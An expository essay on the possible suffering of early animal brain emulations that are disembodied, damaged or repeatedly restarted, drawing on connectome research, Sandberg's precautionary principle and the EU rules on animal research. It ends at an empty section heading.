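# The welfare of animal brain emulations that lack a body or are damaged

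## What an animal brain emulation is and how it could be harmed

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces an animal's behaviour by copying the causal workings of its brain: which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and how each responds to the signals that reach it. No one has yet emulated the brain of a mouse or a monkey. Researchers hope to emulate small brains first and then larger ones, moving from flies to mice to monkeys.

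The first emulations at any stage will probably be poor. They may run without a body, they will contain errors from the scan, and engineers will stop and restart them while looking for faults. If such a model is sentient, meaning it can have good or bad experiences, those conditions might hurt it. This problem is separate from whether anyone should emulate mice at all, and few people have written about it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the technical side of the field at length, but its preface explicitly excludes ethics and consciousness. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote an earlier roadmap in 2008, urged the field to consider ethics early in development, and his own rule is roughly to treat an emulated animal as though it could suffer whatever the original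 could.

### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from the 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but may not reproduce their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

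The distinction between emulating an animal's brain and imitating its behavior matters for welfare because part of the reason for thinking that a mouse can suffer is how its brain works, and only an emulation copies that. A program that merely squeaks on cue gives much weaker grounds for concern.

A damaged model can also meet the definitions of an emulation. The minimum standard set by Zanichelli and colleagues covers seven properties, such as wiring, cell types and timing, but they measure faithfulness separately, so a model can meet the standard and still be inaccurate. They count a model as "whole brain" once it includes 90% of the neurons, so a mouse emulation could lack about seven million neurons and still qualify.

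### From animal to running model

Researchers first record neurons in a living animal while it sees, moves and makes decisions. Electrodes detect individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal, from hundreds or thousands of cells. Microscopes cover far more cells by filming fluorescent indicators that brighten when a neuron is active, but they are too slow to separate many of the spikes. Researchers can also use light-sensitive proteins to switch chosen neurons on or off and observe the effects. Engineers later adjust the model until it matches some of these recordings, and test it against the rest. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or a little over 1% of the brain, at two images a second and with the animal's head clamped in place.

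The next steps destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically to preserve its structure, remove it, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the sections under an electron microscope. The images show single synapses, the junctions between neurons, but very little about which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors are on the other side of the synapse, or which ion channels set how easily a cell fires. Expansion microscopy, a newer method that swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its fine structure, keeps some of this molecular information.

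Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section. It typically errs by splitting one neuron into pieces or merging two into one, and people correct these mistakes by hand, which took 33 person-years for one fly brain. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a matrix whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. A running model also needs the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, which the matrix omits.

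So somebody has to choose a model of the neuron. The usual choice for whole brains is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which in simplified form obeys

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + I_i(t).$$

The voltage $V_i$ leaks back toward its resting value at a rate set by $\tau$, while incoming spikes, represented by $I_i$, raise or lower it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide each cell into compartments and simulate its ion channels, but they require much more data and computing.

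Philip Shiu and colleagues built a fly brain model in 2024 that shows how much the simple version can do. They gave each of its more than 127,400 neurons the same threshold and time constant. They set the strength of each connection to its synapse count times a single constant for the whole brain, and made it positive for excitatory neurons and negative for inhibitory ones. They tuned that constant on one circuit, so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second brought a feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the tuned model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental tests. However, the model has no activity until someone stimulates it, and it has almost none of the slower chemical signalling that shifts a real fly between states such as hunger and sleep.

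More elaborate models have more settings to fit. Different combinations of settings can produce the same recorded activity, so a good match does not prove that the settings are right. This matters for welfare because it suggests that an emulation could pass its tests while its unrecorded inner states differ a good deal from the animal's.

Finally, the engineers run the model and compare its activity with recordings that they held back from the fitting. Ideally, they also connect it to a simulated or robotic body in a closed loop, where the brain model moves the body and the results return to it as sensation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, connecting a body is not yet standard practice, so for now emulations usually run without one.

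Running a mouse brain would take little hardware. One estimate for simple neuron models is that it needs about 0.1 petaflops (a hundred trillion calculations a second), which one modern graphics processor can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is several times what one such processor holds. The speed of the links between processors is also a constraint, but its effect could not be estimated. If the figures are roughly right, a saved mouse brain would fit on an ordinary hard disk, and anyone with the file and a modest cluster could restart it.

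### How far each stage has come

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome, or wiring map, in 1986. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, says in McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that nobody has yet emulated the worm's brain activity. He concludes that wiring alone does not hold enough information.

Maps of the fruit fly's nervous system are now complete. FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton, published a map of a whole female brain in 2024. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes a June 2026 map of the full nervous system, which has about 160,000 neurons. On 3 September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the male equivalent in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.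 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, so modellers can now follow signals out toward the muscles.

Within days, people had posted demonstrations online of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with public code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, the fly had in effect memorised a single music track. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle whose staff helped write the 2025 survey, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years.

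A mouse brain is much harder to map, with about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres. A voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) ten nanometres on a side has a volume of $10^{-15}$ cubic millimetres, so the whole brain contains $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels. At two bytes per voxel, the images take up $10^{18}$ bytes, or one exabyte, compared with about 80 terabytes for a fly brain at the same resolution. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the whole, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of some 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Current projects aim to reconstruct ten cubic millimetres.

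Larger mouse models exist, but they are simulations. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes one of the largest, which models the cortex with nearly ten million neurons. Its makers built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than from the wiring of any one mouse.

Estimates of how long a full map of the mouse brain will take differ by about a factor of three. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated up to 17 years, with $7–21 billion for human correction alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 survey, now estimates about five years and $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, coloured protein tags that distinguish neighbouring neurons, and better tracing software. The McGovern Institute estimates 10 to 15 years. Even the shortest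 of these estimates makes Eon Systems' schedule look optimistic. The company, which says it has connected a fly brain model to a simulated body, plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Monkey emulations are even further off. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues list marmosets and rhesus macaques among the species they had no room to cover. Researchers are deliberately starting with smaller animals. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre, who heads the brain-preservation company Nectome, stressed the need to experiment on lower-order brains before higher ones. This is sensible engineering, but it means the early mistakes will be made on flies and mice.

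### Three ways a run could go badly

A disembodied emulation has no real or simulated body to supply its inputs and carry out its outputs. Suppose a mouse emulation runs without simulated lungs. The neurons that drive breathing would send out signals but receive no feedback. In a living mouse, the same lack of feedback would mean that it had stopped breathing. Nobody knows whether a disembodied emulation would feel anything like suffocation. The concern is inferred from living brains, and it also applies to missing signals from the gut, heart, and skin, and to the missing smells and sounds of companions.

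An emulation is damaged if its wiring or settings differ from the original brain's because of errors or gaps in the data. For example, suppose an emulation has a body, but the tracing software has mistakenly fused two adjacent neurons, one that carried light touch and one that carried pain. A simulated stroke of the fur would then activate the pain pathway. Other errors might have a smaller effect or no noticeable one, and some might set off seizure-like activity across the whole network.

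Restarts can cause severe harm even without either of these faults. For example, engineers might load a checkpoint (a saved state), see the emulated mouse panic, stop it after ten seconds, change one setting and reload. After a thousand attempts, the emulation would have spent 10,000 seconds in panic, close to three hours, although each run was too short for anyone to call it cruel. An experimenter cannot do this to a living mouse, because the first fright would still affect it in the second trial. The reloaded emulation remembers nothing of the earlier runs, and it is far from obvious whether that makes the thousand panics better or worse than one long one.

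In practice, these problems will occur together. Engineers find wiring errors by running the model, so every repair requires some restarts. A crude simulated body might also send the brain signals that are worse than no signals at all.

Permission to emulate a species doesn't settle how much a particular emulation might suffer. A committee that approves mouse emulation has presumably asked how much a mouse can feel and what the research is worth, and both answers are the same for every run of the same file. But the possible suffering differs between runs. One run might put a well-fitted model in a simulated cage with food and bedding, while another might start an uncorrected reconstruction with no inputs, only to see whether it fires.

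Timing makes this worse because a programme would probably get permission to emulate mice after good results with flies, and the first mouse emulations it then ran would be the most faulty. An emulation that works well enough to eat, sleep and explore would come only at the end of the mouse stage, if at all.

An emulation with enough reconstruction errors may produce only noise, in which case it would presumably feel no pain. But as researchers correct those errors to get a working mouse brain, they must produce intermediate versions that are organised enough to feel something and still badly wrong. Nobody can yet say at what stage feeling would begin.

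### Whether software could feel anything

All of this assumes that a computer model can be sentient in the first place, and people who study brains disagree about it.

The argument that an emulation could feel pain usually starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes, that seizes an animal's attention, and that makes it pull away and later avoid the place where it was hurt. An emulation, by definition, copies a brain's causal organisation. If functionalism is true and the copy is detailed enough, an emulated mouse brain is in pain when it is in the state that plays this role.

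A thought experiment best known from the philosopher David Chalmers gives some reason to think that pain doesn't require biological neurons. In it, an animal's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The animal's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to say which replacement would end its pain.

It is unclear how detailed an emulation would have to be to be sentient. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, thinks that whole-brain emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on the brain's functional organisation, but she calls the level of detail required an open question. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider it unresolved whether a faithful emulation needs glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones or individual proteins, and they are asking only about behaviour and neural activity.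 A functionalist can therefore accept that software could in principle be sentient and still doubt that integrate-and-fire neurons would be detailed enough.

Opponents deny that reproducing a brain's organisation, at any level of detail, is enough to produce consciousness. The philosopher John Searle argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulated brain to feel pain than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, because brains evolved to keep a body within the narrow limits in which it survives, and their activity is bound up with the metabolism of their cells. A program has no metabolism and nothing to keep alive. On this view, the emulated mouse without lungs would not feel that it was suffocating.

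Functionalists reply that a simulation can really do some of the things it simulates. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. The dispute is then whether feeling is more like addition or more like rain, which a simulation only represents, and no experiment now available can decide it. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a theorist at MIT who doubts that an emulation would be conscious, says this is because no measurement of consciousness can be trusted without a developed theory of it, and a measure that worked on human brains might fail on machines.

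Someone might take a position in between, agreeing with Seth that feeling grows out of the regulation of a body but holding that a simulated body would be enough. On this view, a brain model with no body may feel little or nothing, and adding simulated lungs and a gut, even if meant kindly, could make suffering possible.

One can accept all of this without believing that present models suffer. Mineault flatly denies that the virtual flies of September 2026 are conscious, and that is a reasonable judgement because these crude models lack synaptic strengths and sensory loops, among other things. The same judgement does not carry over to a mouse emulation that fires spontaneously, learns, and passes every test its makers can devise.

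For that later case, doubt about sentience reduces the expected harm but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who gives a mouse emulation a 5% chance of being sentient, and expects engineers to restart it 10,000 times in a state that would distress a real mouse, should expect 500 distressing episodes on average. The 5% has a basis that a probability for a spreadsheet would lack, because an emulation copies the structure that persuades most people that a mouse can suffer. That is the reply to the obvious objection that the same calculation would protect any program, however unlikely to be sentient, if it ran enough times.

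## Treating a software mouse like a laboratory mouse

A laboratory ready to run a mouse emulation has to decide how to treat it without waiting for philosophers to agree on how likely it is to be sentient. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes the principle of assuming the most, under which researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly.

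A committee can apply the rule without a theory of consciousness. It only has to know which animal the brain came from and what it would let researchers do to that animal. If it would not let a researcher starve a laboratory mouse for four days, it should not let a researcher put a mouse emulation into the state this would produce.

Sandberg's usual example is pinching an animal's tail. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he describes reaching into a cage and pinching a laboratory rat, which squeals and runs away. He then imagines putting on virtual-reality gloves and doing the same to a simulated rat in a simulated cage, and asks whether this is just as bad.

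One reason to think so is the motive of the person doing the pinching. Sandberg writes in the paper that "the same cruel impulse is present" in both cases (quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*). This fits what he calls indirect theories, on which animals do not matter in themselves and our duties toward them are really duties toward humanity (quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*). The pinch would then be wrong even if the simulated rat felt nothing. But the argument gives little protection to a damaged or disembodied emulation. An engineer who starts a faulty model to see whether it fires has no cruel impulse, and neither does one who runs a brain without a body because nobody has built the body yet.

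Those emulations matter because they might themselves be hurt. Sandberg told Live Science that it is better to be safe than sorry, because there will be no easy way to prove whether they can be hurt. Researchers who are kind to an emulation that feels nothing lose some time and perhaps some experiments, which is less serious than carelessly hurting one that feels what a mouse feels. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) describe a similar precautionary argument about human brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

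According to Gizmodo, Sandberg wants researchers to give emulated animals a high quality of life, with virtual painkillers where necessary and richer simulated surroundings if the first ones are too dull. By this standard, a mouse emulation that runs with no surroundings is treated badly even if nothing hurts it.

A laboratory that strictly followed the rule would lose much of what it hoped to gain from emulation. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, Sandberg (2015) describes an emulation as the ideal laboratory animal, but suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. A toxicologist who switched to emulated mice to get around a ban on painful tests would gain nothing unless the emulations suffered less than living mice in the same tests.

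### Where the resemblance runs out

The rule gives clear answers about an emulation that closely resembles its animal. The first mouse emulations won't be that close, so Sandberg's exception matters a good deal for them. He would treat an emulation as the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". When Ars Technica asked for an example of such evidence, he gave the simple case of internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's, which would suggest that the simulation was not close at all. He was warier of activity that resembled an epileptic seizure.

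The exception is reasonable for a model that produces only noise. But a damaged emulation's activity will also differ from a healthy mouse's. A mouse that has had a stroke gives abnormal recordings too, and no vet would conclude from them that it cannot feel pain. If abnormal activity were enough to cancel the rule, the emulations most likely to be suffering would be the first to lose its protection. The exception should require evidence that the activity is too disorganised to support any feeling.

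A committee can better apply the rule to a damaged emulation by comparing it with a living mouse in the same condition. If the tracing software has fused the emulation's touch and pain neurons, the nearest living counterpart is a mouse with a nerve injury that makes light touch painful, and the committee can ask what procedures it would allow on that mouse. This comparison relies on an inference from living brains to emulated ones, and the committee can make it only if someone has found the fault.

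A disembodied emulation has no such counterpart. The nearest would be a mouse that was paralysed, blind, deaf and numb, and could not sense its own breathing. Nobody keeps such mice, so a committee applying the rule has no real case to consult. At best, it can piece together an answer from animals and people who have lost some of these abilities.

The principle also doesn't tell a laboratory what an emulation is feeling now, only what it can feel. For a healthy mouse, or a faithful copy of one, the situation is a decent guide to its feelings. The mouse is probably all right if it has food, bedding and companions, and probably distressed if it is in a trap. In a damaged emulation, this link between situation and feeling may be broken. The emulation might be terrified in a comfortable simulated cage, and the principle would give its keepers no reason to suspect it.

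The principle also doesn't quite assume the most, because it takes the healthy original animal's mental properties as the limit. Sandberg himself told Ars Technica that software might experience something even worse than suffering. A more ordinary possibility is prolonged, intense fear. Fear in a living mouse dies down, partly because other neurons and slower chemical signals damp it. An emulation that lacked those neurons or signals might remain at a level of fear that no living mouse could sustain for long. This is speculation, but the principle doesn't allow for it.

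### Acting without a definition of suffering

Critics have objected that Sandberg's paper discusses the suffering of software without defining suffering or showing how a definition would apply to a program. Without a definition that applies to software, nobody can test the claim that a mouse emulation might suffer, and a laboratory cannot tell whether it is following the rule.

Sandberg accepts that nobody yet understands what suffering is, but he argues that this ignorance should make us as cautious about denying that software suffers as about claiming that it does. He sees one way to get evidence, which is to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. But a programme that works up from small brains to large ones would get that evidence only after it had run all its mouse and monkey emulations.

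The law on living animals supports him. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), which governs animal research in the member states, refers throughout to pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm. It defines "breeder" and "supplier" but none of these four terms. Instead, it counts the use of an animal for science or education as a "procedure" if that use may cause at least as much of any of the four as a competently inserted needle would. Regulators have protected mice on this basis for years, so the lack of a definition isn't by itself a reason to leave emulations out.

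The objection has more force when someone has to grade the harm. People who work with mice can compare a procedure with the needle because they have seen how mice react to both, but nobody has seen a damaged emulation react to anything. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, an essay on suffering in computers, argues more radically that we choose what counts as suffering, whereas we can measure mass. It adds that most people still feel bound to treat two things alike if they differ only in trivial ways. On that view, a faithful mouse emulation should get nearly the same concern as the mouse. A badly damaged one differs in ways that aren't trivial, and somebody would have to decide which differences matter.

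### How European law grades harm to a mouse

In the European Union, treating something like a laboratory mouse has a fairly definite meaning. Researchers need authorisation for each project. The authority weighs the expected harm to the animals against the expected benefits, and assigns each procedure a severity class before the work starts.

Annex VIII of the directive, *Severity Classification of Procedures*, sets out four classes: non-recovery, mild, moderate and severe. A non-recovery procedure takes place entirely under general anaesthesia, from which the animal never wakes. A mild procedure is likely to cause short-term mild pain, suffering or distress, or does not significantly impair the animal's well-being. Abdominal surgery under anaesthesia, with proper pain relief afterwards, is an example of a moderate procedure. Severe procedures include a poisoning test that ends in death and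 several procedures that cause only moderate pain but for a long time. Under European Union rules, assessors choose the class based on the worst effects they expect for an individual animal after the researchers have done everything they can to make the procedure gentler.

Several of the examples in the annex describe hardships that an emulation might share.

| Hardship | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
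|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of company | Short-term solitary caging of adult rats or mice of sociable strains | No example | Complete, prolonged isolation of social species, such as dogs and non-human primates |
| Confinement in a metabolic cage (a small cage for collecting urine and droppings) | Less than 24 hours | Up to 5 days, with movement moderately restricted | Prolonged, with movement severely restricted |
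| Unpleasant stimuli | Brief and mild, and the animal can avoid them | The animal cannot escape, and moderate distress is likely | Inescapable electric shock |
| Lack of food, in adult rats | Less than 24 hours, combined with other minor burdens | 48 hours | No example |
| Inborn defects from genetic alteration or disorders | Mild effects | Moderate effects | Severe and persistent impairment, as in Huntington's disease |

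The entry on isolation may not cover mice. The European Union classes prolonged isolation of social species as severe and gives dogs and non-human primates as examples, so the entry would clearly apply to a monkey emulation. It mentions isolation of mice only in the mild class, for short periods alone. Long isolation of a sociable mouse has no entry of its own. An authority could reasonably call it severe, since dogs and primates are only examples, but the wording does not require this.

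A mouse alone in a cage still has smells, sounds and its own body, so "complete isolation" describes a disembodied emulation better than it describes any caged animal. If living mice are a guide, running such an emulation for a long time belongs in the severe class, while running it for a few seconds may cause mild harm or none.

The entries on unpleasant stimuli suggest another reason to grade such a run strictly. They distinguish between stimuli an animal can escape and those it cannot. A disembodied emulation cannot escape any unpleasant signal, because nothing the brain does can change what reaches it. Even a fault that caused only brief, mild pain would therefore not fit the mild entry.

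The closest precedent for damaged emulations is the breeding of mice with inherited diseases. The directive's definition of a procedure includes any action liable to bring about the birth of an animal in pain or distress above the threshold. European law therefore already treats bringing a suffering animal into existence as something a researcher does to it, and starting a damaged emulation looks much the same. The definition also covers uses with an "unknown outcome", so a laboratory under equivalent rules couldn't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the faulty wiring would do.

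Choosing a severity class in advance is still a problem. A breeder can judge a known mouse strain from earlier litters, but nobody has seen a newly reconstructed brain run before. Norecopa's *Severity Classification* cites a 2018 report on the European system, which complained that Annex VIII gives few examples and that these often describe the procedure instead of assessing its outcome. This would be a bigger problem for emulations, because the procedure is always to load a file and run it, whatever errors the file contains.

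### The upper limit, endpoints and reuse

Article 15 of the directive bans procedures that involve severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to be long-lasting and cannot be eased. The European Union justifies the ban on ethical grounds, saying there should be an upper limit to what animals undergo for science. However, a safeguard clause in Article 55 lets a member state allow such a procedure in exceptional cases, and the authority must review the project afterwards.

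When the ban refers to suffering that cannot be ameliorated, it must mean suffering that nobody can relieve while the animal goes on living. A researcher can end a living mouse's suffering at any time by killing it, so if killing counted as amelioration, the ban would forbid nothing. An engineer might argue that the ban could never apply to an emulation, because anyone at the keyboard can stop the run. But by the same reasoning, if stopping the run is the only way to relieve an emulation, its suffering cannot be ameliorated in the sense the ban intends.

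It is also unclear how to measure "long-lasting". Ars Technica mentions that software brains could run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, one second of computing would equal more than eleven days of experience. Early mouse emulations may well run slower than real mice, so an hour of computing might simulate only a few seconds. A sensible limit would count the time that passes in the emulated brain, and laboratories would have to log it.

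Article 13 requires researchers, as far as possible, to set an early, humane endpoint rather than let an experiment run until the animal dies. The preamble says staff should look for clinical signs of approaching death so that they can kill the animal before it suffers further. Under Article 17, they must also kill an animal at the end of a procedure if it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain.

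Laboratory staff monitor signs such as a mouse's weight, posture and breathing. A disembodied emulation has none of these, so its keepers could not use mouse laboratories' existing endpoints. Before the run, they would have to choose which signs in the neural activity to watch for. They would also need a time limit, because a fatal illness eventually ends a living mouse's suffering, but an emulation left on by mistake would keep running.

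If the rule for laboratory mice applied to mouse emulations, the makers of a damaged emulation would also have a duty to end its life if they could not repair it. By contrast, Sandberg thinks that researchers may owe lasting care to human emulations with brain damage from flawed scans, and might not be allowed to shut them down.

Article 16 restricts when researchers may reuse an animal if they could use a fresh one instead. The earlier procedures must have been mild or moderate, the animal must have fully recovered its health and well-being, the next procedure must not be severe, and a vet must advise on the reuse, taking into account the animal's lifetime experience. In exceptional cases the authority may allow reuse after one severe procedure, but not after two. The European Union thus accepts that sparing one animal may mean using more animals overall.

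How the article applies to checkpoints depends on what counts as the animal. If each run is a new mouse, the limits on reuse never apply, but if the file is the mouse, a checkpoint that had twice produced severe distress could never be run again. The legislators wrote for animals that nobody can reset, so the text gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

The rules on project approval would also suit emulations badly. An authority may take 40 working days to decide on a project, and it must evaluate the project again if researchers make a change that could harm the animals. But an engineer looking for a fault in an emulation may change a setting every few minutes. In practice, a committee would have to approve the debugging routine as a whole, including how many runs it allows and what would end it.

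### Why the directive does not reach software

None of these rules currently applies to an emulation. Article 1 limits the directive to live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. The vertebrates include larvae that feed independently and mammal foetuses in the last third of their development. An emulated mouse is not a live vertebrate, so an EU laboratory could run one without approval under the directive.

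The directive protects the mouse that supplied the brain only while it is alive. Recording from its neurons would normally be a procedure, and the directive lists opening the skull under anaesthesia as an example of moderate severity. But killing a mouse solely for its tissue is not a procedure, and the directive stops applying once the mouse is dead, just before the work that leads to the emulation starts.

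The directive may even encourage painful experiments on emulations. Article 4 requires member states to ensure that researchers use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible, and the European Union describes the full replacement of animals as its final goal. A mouse emulation good enough for a study of pain would be such a method. This conflicts with Sandberg's rule, because a closer resemblance to a mouse strengthens both the legal reason to experiment on an emulation and the moral reason not to.

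Legislators could extend the directive's scope, as they did in 2010 when they added cephalopods and late mammal foetuses. But they justified both additions with scientific evidence that these animals can feel pain or are at greater risk of it, and nobody has comparable evidence about software. Sandberg would protect an emulation until someone shows that it feels nothing, whereas the addition of cephalopods suggests that lawmakers want evidence of feeling before they protect a new group. They do take Sandberg's approach to species the directive already covers, and the preamble states that animals should always be treated as sentient. The case for including emulations would have to rest on precaution, and a legislator who wanted evidence first could reasonably reject it.

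Even if the law did extend to emulations, copying the rules for living animals would protect emulations at some stages of a programme much more than at others. The directive does not cover flies, so a fly emulation would have no legal protection. The first emulation to gain any might be that of a zebrafish larva old enough to feed itself. Mouse emulations would come under the full set of rules, and monkey emulations under stricter ones. Researchers who want to use living monkeys must give scientific reasons why no other species would do, and the authority must review every such project afterwards. An equivalent rule for emulations would stop a laboratory from moving on to monkeys merely because it had managed to emulate a mouse.

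### Who would enforce the rules

Rules of this kind are only useful if someone applies them, and an emulation has unusually little power to make anyone do so. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) starts from a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. Chomanski calls this extreme vulnerability and treats it as one end of a scale. A creature is less vulnerable if more people could supply what it needs, if it needs the thing less, or if the supplier is less free to refuse.

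The people who run an emulation have almost complete power over it. As Sandberg pointed out, anyone with access to the computer can erase or alter an emulation, or copy it without leaving a trace. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza compare the maker of a simulated world to a god, who can change the inhabitants' minds, send disasters and go back to a save point. A mouse emulation depends on its makers for every sensation it has, while a laboratory mouse needs its keepers for food and water but can breathe on its own.

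Chomanski doesn't think this makes it wrong to create emulations. He imagines stray kittens and puppies that will all die before they can feel anything, and a genie that offers to save them by placing them as pets with willing families. He thinks we should accept the offer in a world where everyone always acts justly and refuse it in a world of sadists. The real world lies in between, so the answer depends on whether its institutions give selfish people a reason to treat the animals well. He thinks the same is true of animal emulations.

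He is sceptical of the usual institutions. Licensing boards and inspectors have their own interests and may not know enough to help. He also finds little solid evidence that research review boards protect the people and animals they already cover. He prefers competition for emulations of human minds, because these emulations could earn money, pay a protection agency, and change agencies or countries if their treatment got worse.

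This would not work for mice. An emulated mouse cannot explain what it wants, sign a contract, pay anyone or apply for citizenship, so it could neither bargain nor leave. It would depend on laws like those for living animals. According to Chomanski, the American Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals as well as rats and mice, the animals most used in research, and scholars have found that the authorities do not properly enforce the protections it does contain. Any rule that works by analogy would carry over such gaps, so if American lawmakers treated a software mouse exactly as this Act treats a laboratory mouse, they would exclude it too.

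Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on an emulation's behalf and keep some of the damages if they win. The threat of a lawsuit might deter makers from abusing their emulations, and the chance of a payout would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse. He acknowledges that the people who sue would profit from abuse and might prefer it to happen. He hopes that other institutions would limit this problem, perhaps insurers who sell liability cover to the makers.

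The perverse incentive is worse for emulations than for living animals. Someone with a copy of the file could produce as much evidence of distress as a court wanted by running it until it panicked. Honest plaintiffs would struggle to prove their claims, because they would need access to a private company's computers and would then have to persuade a judge that a certain pattern of simulated spikes was suffering. Until there are agreed signs of distress, a company could answer almost any claim by producing an expert who disagreed.

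Chomanski also assumes away the most important problem for early emulations, which is that engineering errors could cause suffering that nobody can detect. He mentions earlier philosophers who fear this, among them Thomas Metzinger, who wants a complete ban on research into artificial consciousness. But he supposes, for the sake of argument, that researchers have found ways to prevent gratuitous suffering and to detect any that occurs. That may be true once the technology is mature, but it won't be true of the first reconstructed mouse brain, whose makers may be well-meaning, licensed and insured and still not know that it is in pain.

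His definition of vulnerability doesn't fit a disembodied emulation well, for a similar reason. It describes a keeper who has something the animal needs and could refuse to provide it. If nobody has yet built a simulated body that works with a mouse brain, the engineers aren't withholding one and no court could order them to supply it, so they can decide only whether to start the run.

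## A fly brain with a simulated body and a mouse cortex without one

Engineers who run a brain model without a complete body have to decide what, if anything, replaces the signals that would have come from the eyes, skin and gut. Builders of existing models have handled this in quite different ways. The 2024 fly brain model is a useful first example because it has run both with a body and without one.

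### The fly brain by itself

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) give the parameters of the model's leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, and then cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. A spike from an upstream neuron arrives after 1.8 milliseconds as a push of 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, and the push fades within a few milliseconds. The voltage drifts toward its resting value plus whatever push remains, and takes about 20 milliseconds to get most of the way there.

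The input from a spike fades before the voltage can fully respond, so one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron therefore fires only if spikes arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at nearly the same time, or through fewer synapses in quick succession. Nothing else in the model can make a neuron fire, so no neuron would fire if the model ran without stimulation.

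A living fly's brain is never this quiet, and the silence makes the model wrong about some circuits. An inhibitory neuron can only quiet a neuron that is already active, so it has no effect in a silent brain. In living flies, activating a cell type named Phantom makes the animal extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses feeding. That second neuron never fires in the model, so activating Phantom there has no effect.

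The model is silent until experimenters choose a group of sensory neurons and make them fire at random moments around a set average rate. Each run simulates one second and takes about five minutes on a single processor thread. When Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 200 spikes a second, 455 neurons fired and the other 99.6% of the brain stayed silent. With the correct connection strengths, the sugar neurons set off the feeding motor neuron in every simulation. Shuffling those strengths at random reduced this to one simulation in 100.

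A simulated brain with so little activity is unlikely to suffer. It also lacks most of the chemistry relevant to suffering. About 7% of the fly's neurons release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which help signal reward and punishment and regulate arousal in living flies. Shiu and colleagues model these neurons as ordinary excitatory ones.

Even so, one of their experiments shows how a stimulus changes when there is no body. They activated the model's bitter-sensing neurons, which in a living fly lead to avoidance, and a fly that moves away stops tasting the bitter substance. The model had no body to move, so the bitter signal lasted until the run ended.

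The modellers chose to make their fly model silent at rest, but others have chosen differently. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes an earlier and smaller fly model, with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses, built to simulate the brain's resting state.

### From sensation to movement and back

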